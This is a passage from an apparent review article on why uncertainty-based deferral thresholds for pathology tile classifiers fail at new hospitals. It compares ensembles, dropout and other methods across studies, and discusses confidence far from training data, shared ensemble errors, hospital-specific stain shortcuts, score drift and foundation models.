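| Ductal | 93.9% | 0.829 | 0.842 |
| Lobular | 82.3% | 0.663 | 0.678 |

The classifier made about 800 more errors on the lobular set. The healthy tiles were the same in both sets, so all the extra errors were missed tumour tiles. A cut-off that deferred 10% of the correct predictions would catch an estimated 55% of the ductal errors but only 27% of the lobular ones. With a classification threshold of 0.1, which gave the highest accuracy reported for lobular tiles, the ensemble's AUROC for detecting errors fell to 0.593. The networks must have classified most of the missed lobular tumour tiles as normal with low uncertainty.

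This drop is much larger than the one between the Netherlands and Sweden. A laboratory that checked the threshold only on a new hospital's common cancers could miss the threshold's worst failure, because lobular carcinomas would make up too few of the slides to affect the average.

Squamous cell carcinoma raises a different problem. Thagaard and colleagues wanted to know whether uncertainty would reveal a cancer type that was absent from training. They compared tumour tiles from squamous metastases of the head and neck with all the tiles from the new breast-cancer hospital:

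| Method | Accuracy on the squamous slides | AUROC for recognising squamous tiles | Familiar tiles flagged to catch 95% of squamous tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.3% | 0.641 | 97.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 89.0% | 0.598 | 99.3% |
| Ensemble | 89.7% | 0.732 | 92.6% |
| Mixup | 87.5% | 0.863 | 47.5% |

Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion. A tile made of 70% tumour image and 30% normal image gets a target tumour probability of 0.7, so the network is trained to give intermediate answers. This made Mixup the best of the four at recognising squamous tiles, but it was the worst at ranking errors on the colon slides, with an AUROC of 0.715, and the least accurate on every test set. A laboratory could reasonably choose or reject Mixup depending on the task.

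The squamous experiment is too harsh as a test of safety. The classifier's categories were tumour and normal, and it classified nearly nine in ten tiles correctly on the squamous slides, a far higher share than on the colon slides. A network that confidently labels a squamous carcinoma "tumour" has given a useful answer, but its confidence lowers the AUROC. Thagaard and colleagues accept part of this objection, concluding that less differentiated squamous carcinomas, which have lost many of their distinctive features, look too much like adenocarcinoma to count as OOD. When they kept only the five well-differentiated cases, a very small sample, the ensemble's AUROC rose to 0.816.

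The comparison could also make the scores look better than they are. One group contained only tumour tiles, while the other contained both tumour and normal tissue. If networks are generally less certain about tumour than about normal tissue, the AUROC would be above 0.5 even for a score that could not distinguish one cancer from another. The two groups also came from different hospitals. Comparing squamous tumour with breast tumour from the same hospital would have avoided both problems.

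Thagaard and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are ready for clinical use, with reliable uncertainty estimates, if they are used only on the indication and organ they were trained on. They add that "one should not expect current methods to alarm novel abnormalities". Their results support this warning, but the claim that the algorithms are ready for clinical use is harder to justify, because it is based on tiles from one outside breast-cancer hospital, without a fixed cut-off. They also write that none of the methods is sufficient for detecting incorrect predictions.

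### Five hospitals and two kinds of split

In *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues varied which hospitals' slides they trained on, using the 50 slides in the CAMELYON17 collection on which annotators had outlined the tumours. For a "weak" shift, they trained on slides from three hospitals that together used all three scanners, and tested on slides from the other two. For a "strong" shift, they trained on slides from the three hospitals that used 3DHistech scanners and tested on slides from the two that used Philips or Hamamatsu scanners, so both the hospital and the scanner were new.

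They compared a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation and stochastic variational inference, along with an ensemble version of each. Stochastic variational inference learns a bell curve of plausible values for every weight in the network and draws new weights for each run. To measure deferral, they rejected more and more of the test tiles, starting with those with the least confident predictions, and tracked balanced accuracy on the rest. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on tumour tiles and the accuracy on normal tiles, so the more common normal tiles cannot dominate it.

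Rejecting uncertain tiles raised balanced accuracy at both familiar and outside hospitals. The gains were largest at the start and usually slowed after about 20% of tiles were rejected, so the researchers suggested that rejecting around a fifth might often be enough. The exception was test-time augmentation. With this method, accuracy at the outside hospitals in the weak split stopped improving after half the tiles were rejected, and with its ensemble version, accuracy did not improve steadily even at the familiar hospitals.

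The single network's results depend heavily on how the tiles are combined:

| Measure | Weak: training hospitals | Weak: outside hospitals | Strong: training hospitals | Strong: outside hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average balanced accuracy over all rejection rates, tiles pooled | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| Median balanced accuracy per slide, nothing rejected | 0.855 | 0.696 | 0.802 | 0.740 |
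| Median calibration error per slide | 2.6% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

When tiles are pooled across slides, the networks appear to do better at hospitals they were not trained on. Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues trace this to a few outside slides with unusually large metastases, which contain many tiles that are entirely tumour and so easiest to classify. On the median slide, balanced accuracy fell by 16 points in the weak split and 6 in the strong one. The per-slide figure has its own weakness, since missing one tumour tile on a slide with only five lowers it by ten points. It is still the better guide, because one slide with a very large tumour can raise the pooled figure even if the hospital's other slides are no easier.

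The labels "weak" and "strong" also predicted difficulty poorly. Classification worsened more in the weak split, where the scanner was familiar, although the two splits used different outside hospitals and the comparison involves few slides. Calibration followed the labels better, with the calibration error at least doubling for all eight methods in the strong split.

Better deferral did not come with better calibration either. In the strong split, the ensemble of variational networks had the highest average accuracy over all rejection rates at the outside hospitals, 0.974, but also the highest calibration error, 6.1%. The rejection curves don't show how this calibration error would affect a fixed cut-off, because they use a new cut-off for each test set.

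Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues found no method that was best throughout, but recommend ensembles as the most consistent choice. A further experiment, in which they held out one hospital at a time, gives that advice only partial support. They ranked the eight methods by average balanced accuracy over all rejection rates at the held-out hospital:

| Method | Rank at each of the five held-out hospitals | Average rank |
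|---|---|---|
| Single network | 2, 3, 5, 1, 1 | 2.4 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 5, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 3.2 |
| Variational inference | 1, 2, 3, 7, 7 | 4.0 |
| Test-time augmentation, ensemble | 3, 7, 4, 5, 3 | 4.4 |
| Test-time augmentation | 4, 8, 7, 2, 2 | 4.6 |
| Variational inference, ensemble | 8, 6, 1, 3, 6 | 4.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ensemble | 7, 5, 6, 6, 5 | 5.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6, 4, 8, 8, 8 | 6.8 |

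The ordinary single network has the best average rank, and the ensemble of such networks beat it at only two hospitals. Ranks don't show the size of the differences, which may have been tiny. But the ranks varied so much across five hospitals in one country that it suggests almost any method could come out best in a study with one outside hospital. The formula for the score seems to matter even less than the method. In the strong split, confidence was usually slightly better than variance, and the order of the methods was nearly the same with either score.

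The researchers also flipped a quarter of the training tiles' labels at random. A single network's accuracy on clean test tiles fell only from 97.6% to 95.6%, but its calibration error rose from 1.8% to 26.8%. This is probably because the network learned from the wrong labels to assign only about 75% confidence to its answers, which were still mostly right. Random flips are cruder than real disagreements between pathologists, and changing only labels at the tumour's edge raised the calibration error to just 4.7%. Still, labelling habits affect the scale of the uncertainty score, so a cut-off from one training set may mean little for a network trained on another.

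### Lymphoma and tissue from other organs

Uncertainty scores have done better on some diagnoses and tissues that were absent from training. When Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) tested lymph-node classifiers on lymphoma, even the single network reached an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.641 for Thagaard and colleagues' single network on squamous carcinoma. Lymphoma does not obviously look less familiar than squamous carcinoma, since normal lymph nodes and most lymphomas both consist largely of lymphocytes. The classes available to the network may matter more. Squamous carcinoma fits under "tumour", while lymphoma fits neither normal tissue nor breast cancer metastasis, so the network's output is more likely to be uncertain.

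Even in this easier case, a threshold that flagged 95% of the lymphoma also flagged 45% of the familiar tissue with the single network and 29% (interval 12% to 46%) with the ten-head network. This assumes that lymphoma is the positive group, as seems likely. The heads' special loss function accounted for a small part of the improvement, raising the AUROC from 0.874 to 0.887 in a direct comparison.

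*Predictive uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (Linmans, Elfwing and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to foreign tissue in breast and prostate slides, including colon tissue in prostate biopsies. Colon glands look different from prostate glands, so they should be easier to flag than prostate tissue with a new stain. But if Oh and colleagues' objection to this kind of test is right, flagging colon glands may add to the pathologist's work without preventing an error.

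A more recent comparison, *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026), hints at how scores respond to the source of a slide. It used lung cancers from CPTAC as the familiar slides. On tumours of the pancreas, brain, colon and breast, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.775 to 0.809. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a slide's features lie from those of familiar slides relative to their normal spread, had an AUROC of 0.911 to 0.953.

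Two of the test sets contained pancreatic cancer, one from CPTAC itself and one from TCGA. Softmax confidence had nearly the same AUROC on both, 0.809 on CPTAC and 0.807 on TCGA, while the distance score's AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.953. Confidence thus seems to have responded only to the unfamiliar organ, and distance to the change of collection as well. The patients and tumours in the two sets also differed, so lung cancers from a second collection would have made a cleaner test.

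### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues conclude that rejecting uncertain tiles reliably raises accuracy at outside hospitals. *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* uses thresholds to reject out-of-distribution samples for selective prediction and emphasises the limitations of this approach. Both can be right, because a rule can raise accuracy on the samples it accepts by deferring ambiguous tissue from every hospital, while still accepting most of the unfamiliar samples.

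Studies also differ in how hard the new hospital's slides were to classify, and the labels "external" and "out-of-domain" don't indicate this. Thagaard and colleagues' external breast slides and Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' Swedish slides were no harder to classify than the familiar ones, so both studies tested the uncertainty score where the classifier still performed well. In Jaeger and colleagues' CAMELYON17 experiment, accuracy fell by 20 points at the unfamiliar hospital and the score became much worse at ranking errors. The change in accuracy is a better measure of how severe the shift is than the distance between hospitals or the number of new scanners.

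These studies do not establish that training on more hospitals helps, though it ought to. Thagaard and colleagues developed their single network on six hospitals, and its AUROC for detecting errors fell by 0.049 at the new breast-cancer hospital. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used two hospitals, and their single network's AUROC fell by only 0.019. For ensembles, the fall was smaller with six hospitals (0.016) than with two (0.027). The two groups used different networks, test slides and proportions of tumour, any of which could produce differences of this size. A fair experiment would train on one, two, three and four hospitals with the same total number of slides, and test every version on the same outside hospitals.

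Nearly all of this evidence concerns tiles. The most uncertain tiles in Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues' study often lay at the edge of a tumour, where the outline is imprecise. Deferring them raises tile accuracy, but if the rest of a large metastasis is obvious, it may not change any slide's diagnosis. It is also unclear how deferring a fifth of the tiles would affect a pathologist's work. If the deferred tiles were spread evenly, every slide would contain some, and sending each affected slide for review would leave none for the classifier to diagnose alone.

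Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues ran one test on whole slides. They predicted microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that can affect treatment, from 322 colorectal cancer slides in TCGA, and kept the 60 slides from two contributing centres for testing. Averaging the most confident 1% of tile predictions gave an AUROC of 0.624 for the diagnosis, while CLAM, a method that learns how much weight to give each tile, reached 0.717. Rejecting uncertain slides improved CLAM's accuracy by about as much as rejecting uncertain tiles did in the lymph-node tests. An ensemble helped further, but Monte Carlo dropout did not. Rejecting 20% of the 60 test slides leaves 48, so a single error changes the accuracy by about two percentage points.

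## Why the threshold fails when the hospital changes

A threshold can fail at a new hospital in two ways. The uncertainty score may no longer rank wrong answers above right ones, in which case no cut-off works well. Or the ranking may hold while all the scores shift up or down, in which case only the cut-off needs to change. The ranking gets worse when confidence stays high on images very different from the training data, when several networks make the same mistake, or when the model has learned to predict the diagnosis from a hospital's stain. A change of hospital can cause several of these problems at once, and experiments at outside hospitals rarely separate them.

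### High confidence far from the training data

Softmax confidence depends on how far a tile lies from the boundary between the categories, so it can rise on a foreign tile, as in the earlier example of doubled features. A change of stain could have the same effect. With two categories, the probability depends only on the difference between their raw scores, called the logit, z:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

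A tile with a logit of 2 has a probability of 0.88. Suppose another laboratory's stain makes every feature entering the network's last layer 1.5 times as large. If we ignore the layer's constant term, the logit rises to 3 and the probability to 0.95. The tile now looks less like the training tiles, but its uncertainty score has dropped from 0.12 to 0.05.

A cut-off of 0.10 normally accepts tiles with a probability above 0.90. With the new stain, it would accept any tile that would have scored above 0.81 at the old laboratory. A paler stain that halved the features would do the opposite, lowering a probability of 0.88 to 0.73 and sending more tiles to pathologists. Real stains change features unevenly. They may also push a tile across the boundary and well beyond it, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

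Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can grow in this way until it reaches near-certainty. Their result covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, such a network is a linear function of its input, f(x) = Vx + a. The number of possible on-off patterns is finite. If we multiply an image x by an ever larger number α, the pattern eventually stops changing, and from then on the logit between categories 1 and 2 is

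z = α (v₁ − v₂)·x + (a₁ − a₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are rows of V. The logit grows in proportion to α, so the confidence in one category approaches 100%. The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition, and it then holds for almost every starting image. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the raw scores by a constant, does not help. A logit that grows without limit still does so after the division.

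The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images, so they also ran experiments in which they multiplied images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. When they clipped the multiplied images to the valid range of pixel values, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Valid images can therefore trigger the effect, although no scanner would produce these particular images.

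Ordinary photographs from other collections gave milder results. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test set, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100 images, which show other kinds of object. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images, but not by enough for a safe cut-off. A rule that accepted 95% of the familiar images would have accepted 78% of the house numbers and 72% of the CIFAR-100 images. This assumes familiar images are the positive group, as is usual in such tests.

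Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give every category the same probability on noise images, including noise altered to make the networks confident. Average confidence on the house numbers dropped from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 76%. Slides from a second hospital resemble the training slides far more than noise does, so the CIFAR-100 result is probably the better indication of how well this training would work in pathology.

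Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument from confidence to other uncertainty scores. They showed that as one input feature grows without limit and the others stay fixed, the largest softmax probability, the variance, the predictive entropy and the mutual information all settle at fixed values. This happens with a single network, with Monte Carlo dropout and with an ensemble. The main assumption is that, in the region where the input ends up, every raw score in every network depends at least slightly on every feature. This assumption fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the growing feature's axis. In one synthetic example, it failed at only about 6.3% of the plotted points.

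But a score that stops changing can still be high. For a single network, Ulmer and Cinà show that the score settles at complete confidence, provided no two categories respond identically to the growing feature. In an ensemble, however, each network may become certain of a different answer. The variance would then settle at a high value, and a threshold would correctly defer the input. So the theorem rules out scores that keep rising with distance, but it does not prove that an ensemble accepts every distant input. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that the final level depends on how much the networks disagree. In their plots, the large areas of constant uncertainty were less apparent for an ensemble whose training kept its networks different from one another.

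They also leave open whether the result extends to networks with GELU units, which are similar to ReLU but smooth, and are used in many transformers. A feature that grows without limit is also a better model of a laboratory value in a patient's record than of a scanned slide. Both theorems explain how confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't predict how often a new stain will cause this. The clearest biomedical case so far is Meleti and Nirschl's blood-cell network, which was usually more confident about colorectal tissue than about blood cells. In that case, the organ and the task had changed as well as the stain.

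The problem should be smaller when the score depends on distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, whose raw scores are sums over the training examples xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Each term shrinks as x moves away from a training example. When x is far from all of them, every raw score approaches zero and the categories get equal probabilities. The Gaussian process in SNGP works on the same principle, but measures distances between features instead of raw images.

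Evidence on whether this helps at a new hospital is mixed. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) describes a Gaussian process that classifies lymph-node tiles using features from Phikon, a pathology foundation model. It reduced calibration error by up to 88% and the rate of missed tumour by up to 90% compared with a neural network and another type of Gaussian process, with the largest gains when the hospital changed. These figures are the best of several comparisons, and a lower calibration error does not show how many wrong answers would pass a fixed cut-off.

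*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) reports on an SNGP model trained on one collection of retinal photographs and tested on another. The model separated diseased from healthy eyes poorly and was poorly calibrated, and its uncertainty did not reliably flag the cases of disease it missed. This may have been because those eyes had nearly the same features as healthy eyes in the training set. Internal validation alone could have made the model look more robust.

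### Networks that share the same mistake

An ensemble can detect an unfamiliar slide only if its members disagree about it, and members trained on the same slides may not disagree. If tumour nuclei are darker than normal ones throughout the training set, every member may learn to treat dark nuclei as tumour.

Suppose a new laboratory overstains a normal tile, and all five members of such an ensemble give it a tumour probability of 0.95. The mutual information is zero and the predictive entropy is only 0.29 bits, so a cut-off of 0.5 bits on entropy would accept the wrong answer. Adding 50 more networks that rely on colour would not change either value. If two of the original five relied on nuclear shape instead and returned 0.10, the average probability would be 0.61. The entropy would rise to 0.96 bits and the mutual information to 0.61 bits, so the same cut-off would defer the tile.

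*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), about networks that replace slow engineering simulations, also warns that when ensemble members converge on highly correlated solutions, they produce narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. Whether members disagree on unfamiliar inputs therefore needs to be tested experimentally.

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested ensembles trained on photographs from 200 ImageNet categories against three sets of unfamiliar images. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among an ensemble's members, did no better than the entropy of a single network. The ensemble's predictive entropy did do better than the single network's. But so did the average of the members' individual entropies, which ignores disagreement, and this average beat predictive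 entropy on two of the three sets. The ensemble's benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging several imperfect scores.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion using milder shifts, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet V2, a newer test set built to resemble the original. Any difference in the ensemble's uncertainty between familiar and shifted images came from the average uncertainty of the single networks. The networks disagreed more on shifted images because each was more uncertain, so their disagreement gave little warning beyond their individual uncertainty. If every network stays confident on a new stain, the ensemble probably will too.

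Results on pathology tiles depend on the uncertainty score. Oh and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well different scores detected errors on artificially corrupted tiles. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and tested on colorectal tiles, mutual information, which measures disagreement among four networks, reached 0.26, while the softmax confidence of a single network reached 0.50. With one of the ResNets pretrained on pathology tiles and tested on breast tissue, mutual information did better, at 0.30 against 0.21. Mutual information did worse than a single network's confidence in at least 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset, network and starting weights.

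The ensemble's predictive entropy was a safer choice. It did slightly better than the single network's confidence in most combinations, which fits the idea that averaging helps more than disagreement does. In the two examples above, its values were 0.50 and 0.25, close to or better than the single network's.

These were digital corruptions, not slides from another hospital. The most suggestive evidence from real slides is Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' comparison of breast cancers. Five networks together were barely better than one at ranking their errors on lobular tiles (AUROC 0.678 against 0.663). All five had trained on slides from the same two hospitals and seem to have missed many of the same tumour tiles. But nobody traced those errors to a shared colour or texture cue, and lobular cancer is also harder for pathologists to see.

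There is, however, a good argument for using ensembles. *Shifts* (2021), which introduced a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, recommends them partly because each member can learn different spurious correlations, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but aren't part of what defines it. Averaging the members' predictions then cancels some of the effects of these cues. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) develops this idea and finds that an ensemble can lower the risk of failure after a shift even when it barely improves performance on familiar data.

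An ensemble can fail at far fewer hospitals if its networks rely on different cues. Suppose it has five networks, each relying on one cue, and a new hospital has a 20% chance of making any given cue misleading. If all five share a cue, the ensemble fails at 20% of hospitals. If each uses its own cue, and the cues fail independently, three or more are misleading at only about 6% of hospitals, and the ensemble fails there. At many of the others, one or two networks would disagree with the rest, which would raise the uncertainty score.

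A new hospital's stain can change the colour of every nucleus and the contrast of every edge, so cues that look separate in the training data may fail together. Training ensemble members on slides from different hospitals, or with different colour alterations, might make their mistakes less alike. Varying only the random starting weights offers weaker protection, because every member still learns from the same slides, with the same accidental links between stain and diagnosis.

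### Hospital signatures tied to the diagnosis

Such links arise easily in large collections because hospitals differ in both their patients and their slides. Howard and colleagues measured the consequences in TCGA, using slides of the two main types of lung cancer and of breast, colorectal, kidney, and head and neck cancers.

They first trained networks to name the hospital that had supplied each slide. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer. A network given only clinical information about the patients and tumours averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the networks' performance. Most of what identifies a hospital seems to come from how it prepared and scanned the tissue.

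An experiment by Howard and colleagues on slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, supports the same conclusion. They raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 of 69 slides by no more than 5%, and a network distinguished the altered slides from the rest perfectly. Even the most effective colour correction they tried reduced the AUROC only to 0.934.

Stain normalisation, which adjusts an image's colours towards a common standard, did not hide which hospital a slide came from in the full collection either. With every method tested, including conversion to greyscale, the average AUROC for recognising the hospital stayed above 0.850 in all six cancers. Normalisation reduced some of the differences in average colour but had little effect on texture, the way the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies together. Removing the remaining texture differences would risk removing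 information about the tumour as well.

A network's ability to recognise which hospital a slide came from does harm when the hospital also predicts the label. To find out how often this happens, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features, and evaluated each with two kinds of three-part cross-validation. In the standard version, patients from one hospital could appear in both the training and test data. Preserved-site cross-validation kept all of a hospital's patients in the same part. An optimisation procedure grouped the hospitals so that each part had a similar mix of labels.

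Keeping hospitals together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict in the standard test, 51 had a lower AUROC in the stricter one, and the networks could no longer detect 20 of them reliably. Some of the larger changes were:

| Feature predicted from the slide | Cancer | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
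| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression | Lung, squamous | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |

AUROC values well below 0.5 may mean that a cue learned at one group of hospitals predicted the opposite result at another. They may also be due to chance, since some of these genetic changes are rare. Howard and colleagues add that the stricter test can hide a true biological link if it occurs at only one hospital. Still, the overall pattern is hard to dismiss, and it persisted after colour correction. With greyscale images, for example, 84.6% of the predictable features still had a lower AUROC when each hospital's slides were kept together. Normalisation helped somewhat. The networks could no longer detect 35.7% of features without it, compared with 17.5%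 with the Macenko method, which is designed for histology stains.

The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast-cancer set where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other slides from Chicago made significantly more false predictions of African ancestry there than networks trained without them. The comparison included only three patients of European ancestry, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the networks using the appearance of the hospital's slides as a shortcut to predicting ancestry.

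Howard and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, but such a shortcut could make a threshold fail. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of slides from two hospitals, with tumour present in 90% of hospital A's slides and 10% of hospital B's. A new slide's tissue is completely ambiguous, so the tissue alone would give a logit of 0 and a tumour probability of 0.5. If the slide looks as if it came from hospital A, a network that has learned the pattern can add ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to the logit. This raises the probability to 0.90, and the answer passes an uncertainty cut-off of 0.2.

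At hospital A this confidence is justified, because nine in ten ambiguous slides there would show tumour. Neither a calibration test on further slides from A nor a cut-off chosen on them would reveal the problem. Suppose a third hospital uses a similar stain, but only half of its slides show tumour. The network still returns 0.90 for the ambiguous slides, the rule still accepts them, and half of those answers are wrong. The members of an ensemble trained on A and B would probably agree, since the shortcut improves each member's performance on the training slides.

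There are many opportunities for this in TCGA, because dozens of its sites sent only one type of cancer. Dehkharghanian and colleagues used features from two networks with the same structure to identify a slide's source. Accuracy was 70% with the network trained on images of everyday objects and more than 86% with KimiaNet, which was trained to classify cancers in TCGA. Training on cancer types thus seems to have made the hospital easier to recognise, although training on pathology images in general could explain some of the difference. Larger encoders have not removed the problem. In *HERO*, their company's report on its own foundation model, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) found that most of the encoders they compared grouped CAMELYON tiles by hospital before metastasis status.

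Howard and colleagues found much less harm when the answer was plainly visible in the tissue. Keeping hospitals together made no difference to how well the network predicted tumour grade in head and neck cancer, or HER2 status (whether a tumour makes too much of a particular growth-signal protein) in breast cancer. It barely affected how well the network told lobular from ductal breast cancer, or predicted hormone-receptor status or the grade of kidney tumours. The AUROC for recognising mucinous colorectal cancer fell from 0.788 to 0.712, but the network could still detect it.

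This may help explain why the lung-cancer thresholds of Dolezal and colleagues worked well at outside hospitals, since telling adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma depends mainly on visible tissue structure. This shortcut is also less useful in the lymph-node studies, because tumour and normal tiles can come from the same slide, and a stain that is the same on both cannot separate them. A threshold for predicting mutations or survival deserves more suspicion, because the network has less visible evidence to use and recognising the hospital can improve its predictions more.

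### Scores that drift while the cut-off stays

A classifier may avoid all these problems, so that its uncertainty still ranks errors well, and the threshold can nevertheless fail because the whole range of scores has moved. Suppose that at the hospital where a laboratory set its cut-off, right answers have an average uncertainty of 0.20 and wrong answers an average of 0.35. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the cut-off is 0.28. A new hospital then raises or lowers every score by 0.06. If it sends 1,000 slides and the classifier is wrong on 80 of them, the results are:

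| | All scores fall by 0.06 | No change | All scores rise by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers deferred | 0.3% | 5% | 34% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 42% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Slides accepted | 951 | 876 | 603 |
| Error rate among accepted slides | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| AUROC for errors | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The AUROC stays the same because the slides keep the same order when ranked by uncertainty. But a fall of 0.06 in the uncertainty scores multiplies the laboratory's error rate by nearly five, and a rise of the same size more than triples the number of deferred slides.

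An upward drift is easy to notice, since the pathologists' queue grows from 124 slides to 397. A downward drift shrinks the queue to 49, and the extra errors stay hidden until somebody checks the accepted slides. A stain that increases all the logits by half, as in the earlier example, would cause a downward drift because it would lower every uncertainty score while preserving the order of the tiles by confidence.

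In practice, scores shift by different amounts, and the ranking usually changes somewhat too. The breast slides studied by Hernandez and colleagues come close to the simple case. Their ranking changed little at the second hospital, but the fixed cut-off on the predicted diagnosis cleared almost no negative slides there.

A 2023 experiment in a related field measured how much worse an uncertainty cut-off works on new data. The models used gene activity instead of slides to identify the organ or tissue where a cancer had started. The researchers trained them on 8,202 primary tumours of 32 types from TCGA and set aside another 1,434 for validation. They then tested them on 392 metastatic tumours from TCGA, 479 metastases from another collection and 461 samples from their own collection. They compared an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, dropout with a constraint similar to the one SNGP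 uses to keep different inputs distinct, and an ensemble of these constrained networks.

All four models classified about 97% of the validation tumours correctly. On test samples whose cancer types had appeared in training, their accuracy was between 80.3% and 82.0%. Their calibration error differed far more. It was 16% for the ordinary network and 5% for the ensemble and the constrained network.

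The researchers also calculated a measure that combines uncertainty ranking with accuracy. They replaced the most uncertain predictions with the correct answers, a few at a time, and averaged the accuracy after each step. The four models scored between 93.25% and 93.67%, which suggests that the choice of model makes little difference.

To include the effect of a fixed cut-off, they devised another measure, the area between the development and production curves (ADP). It works as follows:

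1. Choose a target accuracy, and find the uncertainty cut-off that reaches it on the validation data.
2. Apply the same cut-off to the test data and record how far the accuracy of the accepted answers falls below the target.
3. Repeat this for targets from 97.5% to 99.0% and average the losses.

The average loss was 4.28 percentage points for the constrained dropout network and 9.24 for the ordinary one. A laboratory expecting about 98% accuracy would have got roughly 94% with the first and 89% with the second. The different scales of the two measures do not explain the contrast between them. On the ranking measure, the lowest score's shortfall from 100% was only about 7% larger than the highest score's, while the largest loss at a fixed cut-off was more than twice the smallest.

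Drift caused only some of these losses. The test data also included cancer types absent from training, and every answer to those counted as wrong. The models confidently classified all 40 acral melanomas, which grow on the palms, soles and nail beds, as the ordinary skin melanoma they had learned. A clinician might not consider that a serious mistake. ADP also ignores coverage, so a model can lower its loss by deferring more cases. The three alternatives to the ordinary network had higher uncertainty on the test data, so the size of their improvement means little unless we know how many more samples they deferred. Still, the experiment shows that models with almost identical ranking scores can behave very differently once the cut-off is fixed.

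The tests of conformal limits at other hospitals showed that a statistical guarantee does not prevent drift. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tests models on questions about medical images, and its certified threshold likewise limits the error rate only for questions that are exchangeable with those used for calibration. A fixed cut-off is safe from drift when the new slides are exchangeable with the calibration slides, for example when both come from the same laboratory, scanner and mix of patients, and nothing in the process has changed. Without exchangeability, the cut-off may still work if a new hospital happens to produce scores in the same range.

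If pathologists have diagnosed some of the new hospital's slides, the AUROC for errors on those slides helps to distinguish drift from a loss of ranking. In Thagaard and colleagues' study, the ensemble's AUROC barely fell at the new breast-cancer hospital, so if a fixed cut-off had failed there, moving it would probably have solved most of the problem. The ranking was poor for the lobular cancers in Sweden, so a stricter cut-off could catch more of the missed tumour only by also deferring a large share of the correct answers.

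## Whether pathology foundation models solve the problem

Most of the classifiers in the experiments so far learned from at most a few thousand slides. Developers now often start from a pathology foundation model, an encoder already trained on a far larger collection to turn tiles into lists of features. They leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on its features. If the features describe tissue the same way whichever laboratory prepared it, the classifier should make fewer errors at a new hospital, and its uncertainty scores should stay in their usual range.

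### What pretraining could change

UNI was trained on 100,000 slides, Prov-GigaPath on 171,000 and Virchow2 on 3.1 million. Collections this large probably include many more stains and section thicknesses than CAMELYON. The training is also self-supervised, so it uses no diagnoses. The encoder typically learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same tile. It therefore cannot learn to link a hospital's stain to a diagnosis, as the networks in Howard and colleagues' experiments could. The small classifier does learn from diagnoses, but it has far fewer weights, which should limit how many accidental cues it can pick up.

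A foundation model's features may still record the hospital along with the tissue, and the small classifier can use both. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) points out that self-supervised training rewards any pattern that recurs in the slides. A laboratory's stain recurs as reliably as the shape of a nucleus. Colour also helps the model match two copies of one tile, because the copies usually have similar colours. A large collection of slides may also come from only a few hospitals. Virchow2's slides came from one cancer centre, and those for UNI and Prov-GigaPath each came from one health system.

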